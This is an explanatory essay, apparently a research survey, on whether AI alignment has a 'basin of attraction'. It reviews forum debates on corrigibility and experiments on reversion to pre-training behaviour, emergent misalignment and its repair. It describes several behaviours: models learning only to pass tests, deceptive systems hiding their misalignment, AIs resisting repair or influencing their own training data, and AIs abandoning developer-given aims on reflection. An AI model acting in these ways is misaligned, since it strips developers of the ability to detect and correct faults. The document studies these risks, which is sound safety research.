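One commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. He argued that careful methods of reasoning could correct themselves, because people are less likely to be mistaken about broad principles of thinking than about particular values. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be that careful, since he could count at most three people working full-time on such questions in relation to AI.

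A basin that is thin in only one direction can still be easy to leave. Suppose a basin extends 1 unit either way in 99 directions but only 0.01 in the hundredth. A push of size 0.5 in a random direction moves the state by about 0.05 in each direction, so it leaves the basin about 84% of the time. Testing only the other 99 directions would not reveal this.

Another reply was that corrigibility at least avoids making the wrong values permanent, whereas a value learner might commit to its best guess. Dai answered that the risk is still very high with a corrigible AI, because overseers who don't want to hear objections could make their own mistakes permanent. He suggested that a value learner might even be safer, since people could inspect what it had learned about their attitude to criticism and see the problem.

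A third commenter asked whether the process has only one end point. People shape the AI through their corrections, and the AI shapes the society in which the next generation grows up. Every step could satisfy everyone alive at the time, and the steps could still lead over several generations to a stable society that people today would rightly reject.

### Tests that a system applies to itself

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Stuart Armstrong finds a related weakness in many proposals for making values converge. In these proposals, a person or an AI revises its values until it no longer wants to change them. The test for whether the process has finished therefore uses only the final values, not the original ones.

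Errors make it more likely that the process stops in the wrong place. Armstrong's example is someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Dropping either value makes the rest much easier to reconcile, and a dropped value seldom comes back. As with repeated rewrites, the small chance of losing a value at each revision adds up. A system that had lost one would still pass its own consistency test, perhaps more easily than before.

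Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy: prevent errors during the process, specify most of the right values in advance, stay close to the starting point, or learn to recognise and avoid bad end points. Staying close brings the original values back into the test, but it also limits how much a system can correct those values if they were wrong. Some commenters doubted that values should settle at all, since human values have kept changing with society. They suggested judging the process of change instead of its end point.

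### Testing the ship on a lake

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a December 2025 critique, argues that the basin is an abstract name for trial-and-error engineering. Developers find a fault, work out its cause and fix it, and corrigibility is supposed to keep the AI from interfering. This works only while tests still reveal faults.

The critique compares AI developers to someone who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests can reveal leaks and drag, but protection against storms and salt has to come from theory. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped to run ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. Developers have no good theory of how today's training will carry over to that situation. Training against each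 bad behaviour they see removes the behaviour but may leave its cause in place.

For example, suppose an AI has 100 flaws, tests can reveal 90 of them, and each round of repairs removes half of the visible ones. After seven rounds, fewer than one of the 90 is left on average, but all ten hidden flaws remain. If a fifth of the repairs only teach the AI to pass the test, the number of hidden flaws rises to 28 while the test results keep improving. The reactor's temperature also improved misleadingly before its controller broke down.

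A corrigible AI could warn its developers, but the critic expects it to be guessing about its future self, much as they would be. People, too, may not notice a desire until they have a realistic chance of satisfying it. One commenter asked why an AI couldn't report a problem when it was just beginning to feel the effects. The critic agreed that it could, but thought such changes of mind usually happen quickly once someone pays attention to the question. The commenter replied that people often leave a religion in stages.

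The faster an AI moves away from alignment, the less warning its developers get. If its willingness to cooperate fades over a month and it reports on itself weekly, developers get about four reports during the decline. If the change happens within a single train of thought, they may get none.

Dearnaley replied that a more capable AI would do more of the correcting itself, because it would treat people's objections as evidence about what they want, and a good reasoner never stops learning from evidence. Suppose the AI puts the odds at a million to one that people want some action, and they object. If an objection is ten times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right, six independent objections bring the odds down to even. But if the AI thinks people mostly object because they are confused, it might treat an objection as only 1.1 times as likely when it is wrong, and it would then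 take about 145.

Dearnaley accepts that an AI that understood human values better than people do would eventually stop deferring to them, and he thinks it is impossible to ask for more. The critic answered that corrigibility is supposed to keep an AI correctable despite its designers' mistakes, which could include using a factor of 1.1 that should have been 10.

The critique calls the trial-and-error path "near guaranteed to fail". That estimate comes from imagining flaws that tests would miss and intuitively judging how likely each one is, a method its author admits is hard to use without bias. The lake argument makes a convincing case that clean test results can't rule out a hidden flaw, but it doesn't give the probability that one exists.

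### Hidden misalignment is a narrow target too

Aligned behaviour may be a narrow target, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in a post on whether AI systems drift into misalignment that hidden misalignment is a narrow target too. To stay hidden, a system that drifts at random would have to end up behaving well wherever anyone is looking and badly elsewhere. Most random faults would be easier to notice.

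Whether this is reassuring depends on what happens after the fault appears. Suppose half of all updates are harmless, 49.5% do visible damage and 0.5% do hidden damage. Developers reject the updates that do visible damage, so about 1% of those they accept do hidden damage. After 100 accepted updates, there is a 63% chance that at least one did hidden damage.

But the fault also has to stay hidden. If each later update has a 20% chance of exposing it, and developers then restore a clean version, the system has a hidden fault only about 5% of the time in the long run. Random drift therefore makes both concealment and alignment harder to maintain.

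This protection disappears if the system deliberately hides its misalignment. It would then correct small slips that might expose it, so hidden misalignment would have its own basin of attraction. The risks from undirected drift and from a deceptive system therefore need separate estimates.

### What a measured basin would require

"Basin" is only a metaphor until someone specifies, among other things, the system's state, including whether the trainers are part of it. That choice determines whether OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o counts as the system recovering by itself or as outside intervention.

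Testing for a return to alignment also requires a measure of distance from aligned behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the usual measure, a single rate of misaligned answers, depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. Its proposed benchmark scores eight behaviours separately against matched controls. A model that shows one harmful behaviour 40% of the time and never shows the other seven has an average rate of 5%. If training changed the model so that it showed all eight 5% of the time, the average would stay the same.

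The update rule matters just as much. A model with frozen weights and no memory has no way to return to alignment after a disturbance. Ordinary training on unrelated data, training aimed at the fault, and designing a successor with the AI's help are different processes, and their basins of attraction could differ.

Finally, researchers have to measure whether a disturbed system returns to its earlier behaviour. They could disturb one of two identical copies, run the same update rule on both without any data chosen to repair the damage, and check whether the distance between their behaviours shrinks. Repeating this with random disturbances would estimate the system's basin stability, though these tests would help little if the basin were riddled.

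### A pull towards pre-training

The best-known evidence of language models returning to earlier behaviour suggests that they move away from alignment. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which they learn from huge amounts of text. The paper calls this *elasticity* and compares it to the behaviour of springs. When further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data are a million times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly a million times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data.

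The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. It also assumes the model learns from all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training loss was lower when later versions learned from earlier ones in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets, but the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If earlier versions give simpler answers, that could explain part of the gap.

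In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with more good training behaved better at first, but their behaviour worsened faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models nearing their pre-training behaviour. Larger models and models with more pre-training also declined faster at first.

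Each of these models reverted only after researchers trained it on more data, and unsafe examples would make a model less safe even if it had no tendency to revert. Training on neutral data would be a better test. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples and argues that reversion comes mainly from those where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training target.

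If the pull is real, it is the opposite of what Christiano hoped for, at least in models of this kind. A developer who kept training an aligned model for some other purpose would then have to keep realigning it.

### Emergent misalignment and its repair

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This spread of a disturbance beyond the training task is called *emergent misalignment*. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training on correct data realigned such a model and reduced the activity of the internal features most responsible for the misalignment.

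Realigning a model can take very little training. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites work in which researchers started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They realigned it within 35 training steps, using either secure code or correct health advice. They suspected that the health advice mainly suppressed the misalignment, in which case its cause might remain.

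The same paper cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that suggests models settle more naturally into misalignment. A model trained on bad examples from one narrow area can learn to misbehave only in that area, but only if the training includes an extra penalty. Without the penalty, it becomes broadly misaligned, which Soligo and colleagues found to be the more stable and efficient solution.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) tested whether a model's training history affects how easily its alignment can be shifted again. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion weights, and 6,000 financial questions, each with one safe and one risky answer. In one series of runs, they trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. In the other, they started with safe answers. During training, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times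 each, and another language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

In Rao and colleagues' first tests, the safe training answers were much longer than the risky ones. The misaligned model recovered within 40 safe examples and then stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on risky answers again, which looked like strong evidence of a basin. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model.

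With matched data, the model tended to stay where the last disturbance left it rather than return to its earlier state. This result comes from one base model and mostly one dataset, so it doesn't rule out a basin (a set of states the model returns to after a disturbance) elsewhere. It does show that an unrelated property of the training data can produce what looks like a basin.

### What models have recovered from

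| Disturbance | What happened | What brought the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering update to GPT-4o | Earlier behaviour returned | Staff restored the old weights |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code | Realigned within 35 steps | Trainers supplied correct data |
| Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on risky advice (Rao and colleagues) | Realigned, but could be misaligned again | Trainers supplied safe answers |
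| Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B fine-tuned on unsafe answers (Ji and colleagues) | Safety fell, then levelled off | Nothing; no repair attempted |
| Closed groups of Qwen3-8B agents that trained themselves or stored memories | Safety declined over 20 rounds | Nothing; no repair attempted |

With help, current models have recovered from bad fine-tuning and from a faulty update. Developers can use these repairs if they notice the problem and still have good data or a clean copy of the model. A more capable system could make these conditions harder to meet by hiding the problem, influencing the data or resisting the repair.

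An AI's own thinking could also disturb its alignment. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* that, to complete long tasks, an AI needs to step back from failing plans. If it learns to reconsider any part of a plan whenever doing so would change its next action, it may also reconsider the high-level aims that keep it aligned, and abandon any that it rejects on reflection.

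To look for early signs, they told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, using equations that could not be solved that way. They then compared when each model changed method with when it judged, if asked, that it should. A separate experiment measured how stable the models' preferences were. The more capable model changed method closer to the point at which it judged it should, and its preferences were less stable. Each result compares only two models, both now old, and none of the experiments tested whether a model would abandon an aim its developers had given it.

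The experiments on reversion and realignment also don't test Christiano's central claim, that an AI with imperfect values would help to improve its successor's values, because researchers chose the training data in all of them. To test it, researchers could plant a small fault in a model, then let each version choose some of the next version's training data for many generations. In a control group, the researchers would choose that data at random. If the fault shrank faster when the models chose the data, that would be evidence of a basin. Repeating the experiment with larger faults and more capable models would show where the basin ends and whether it narrows as capability grows.
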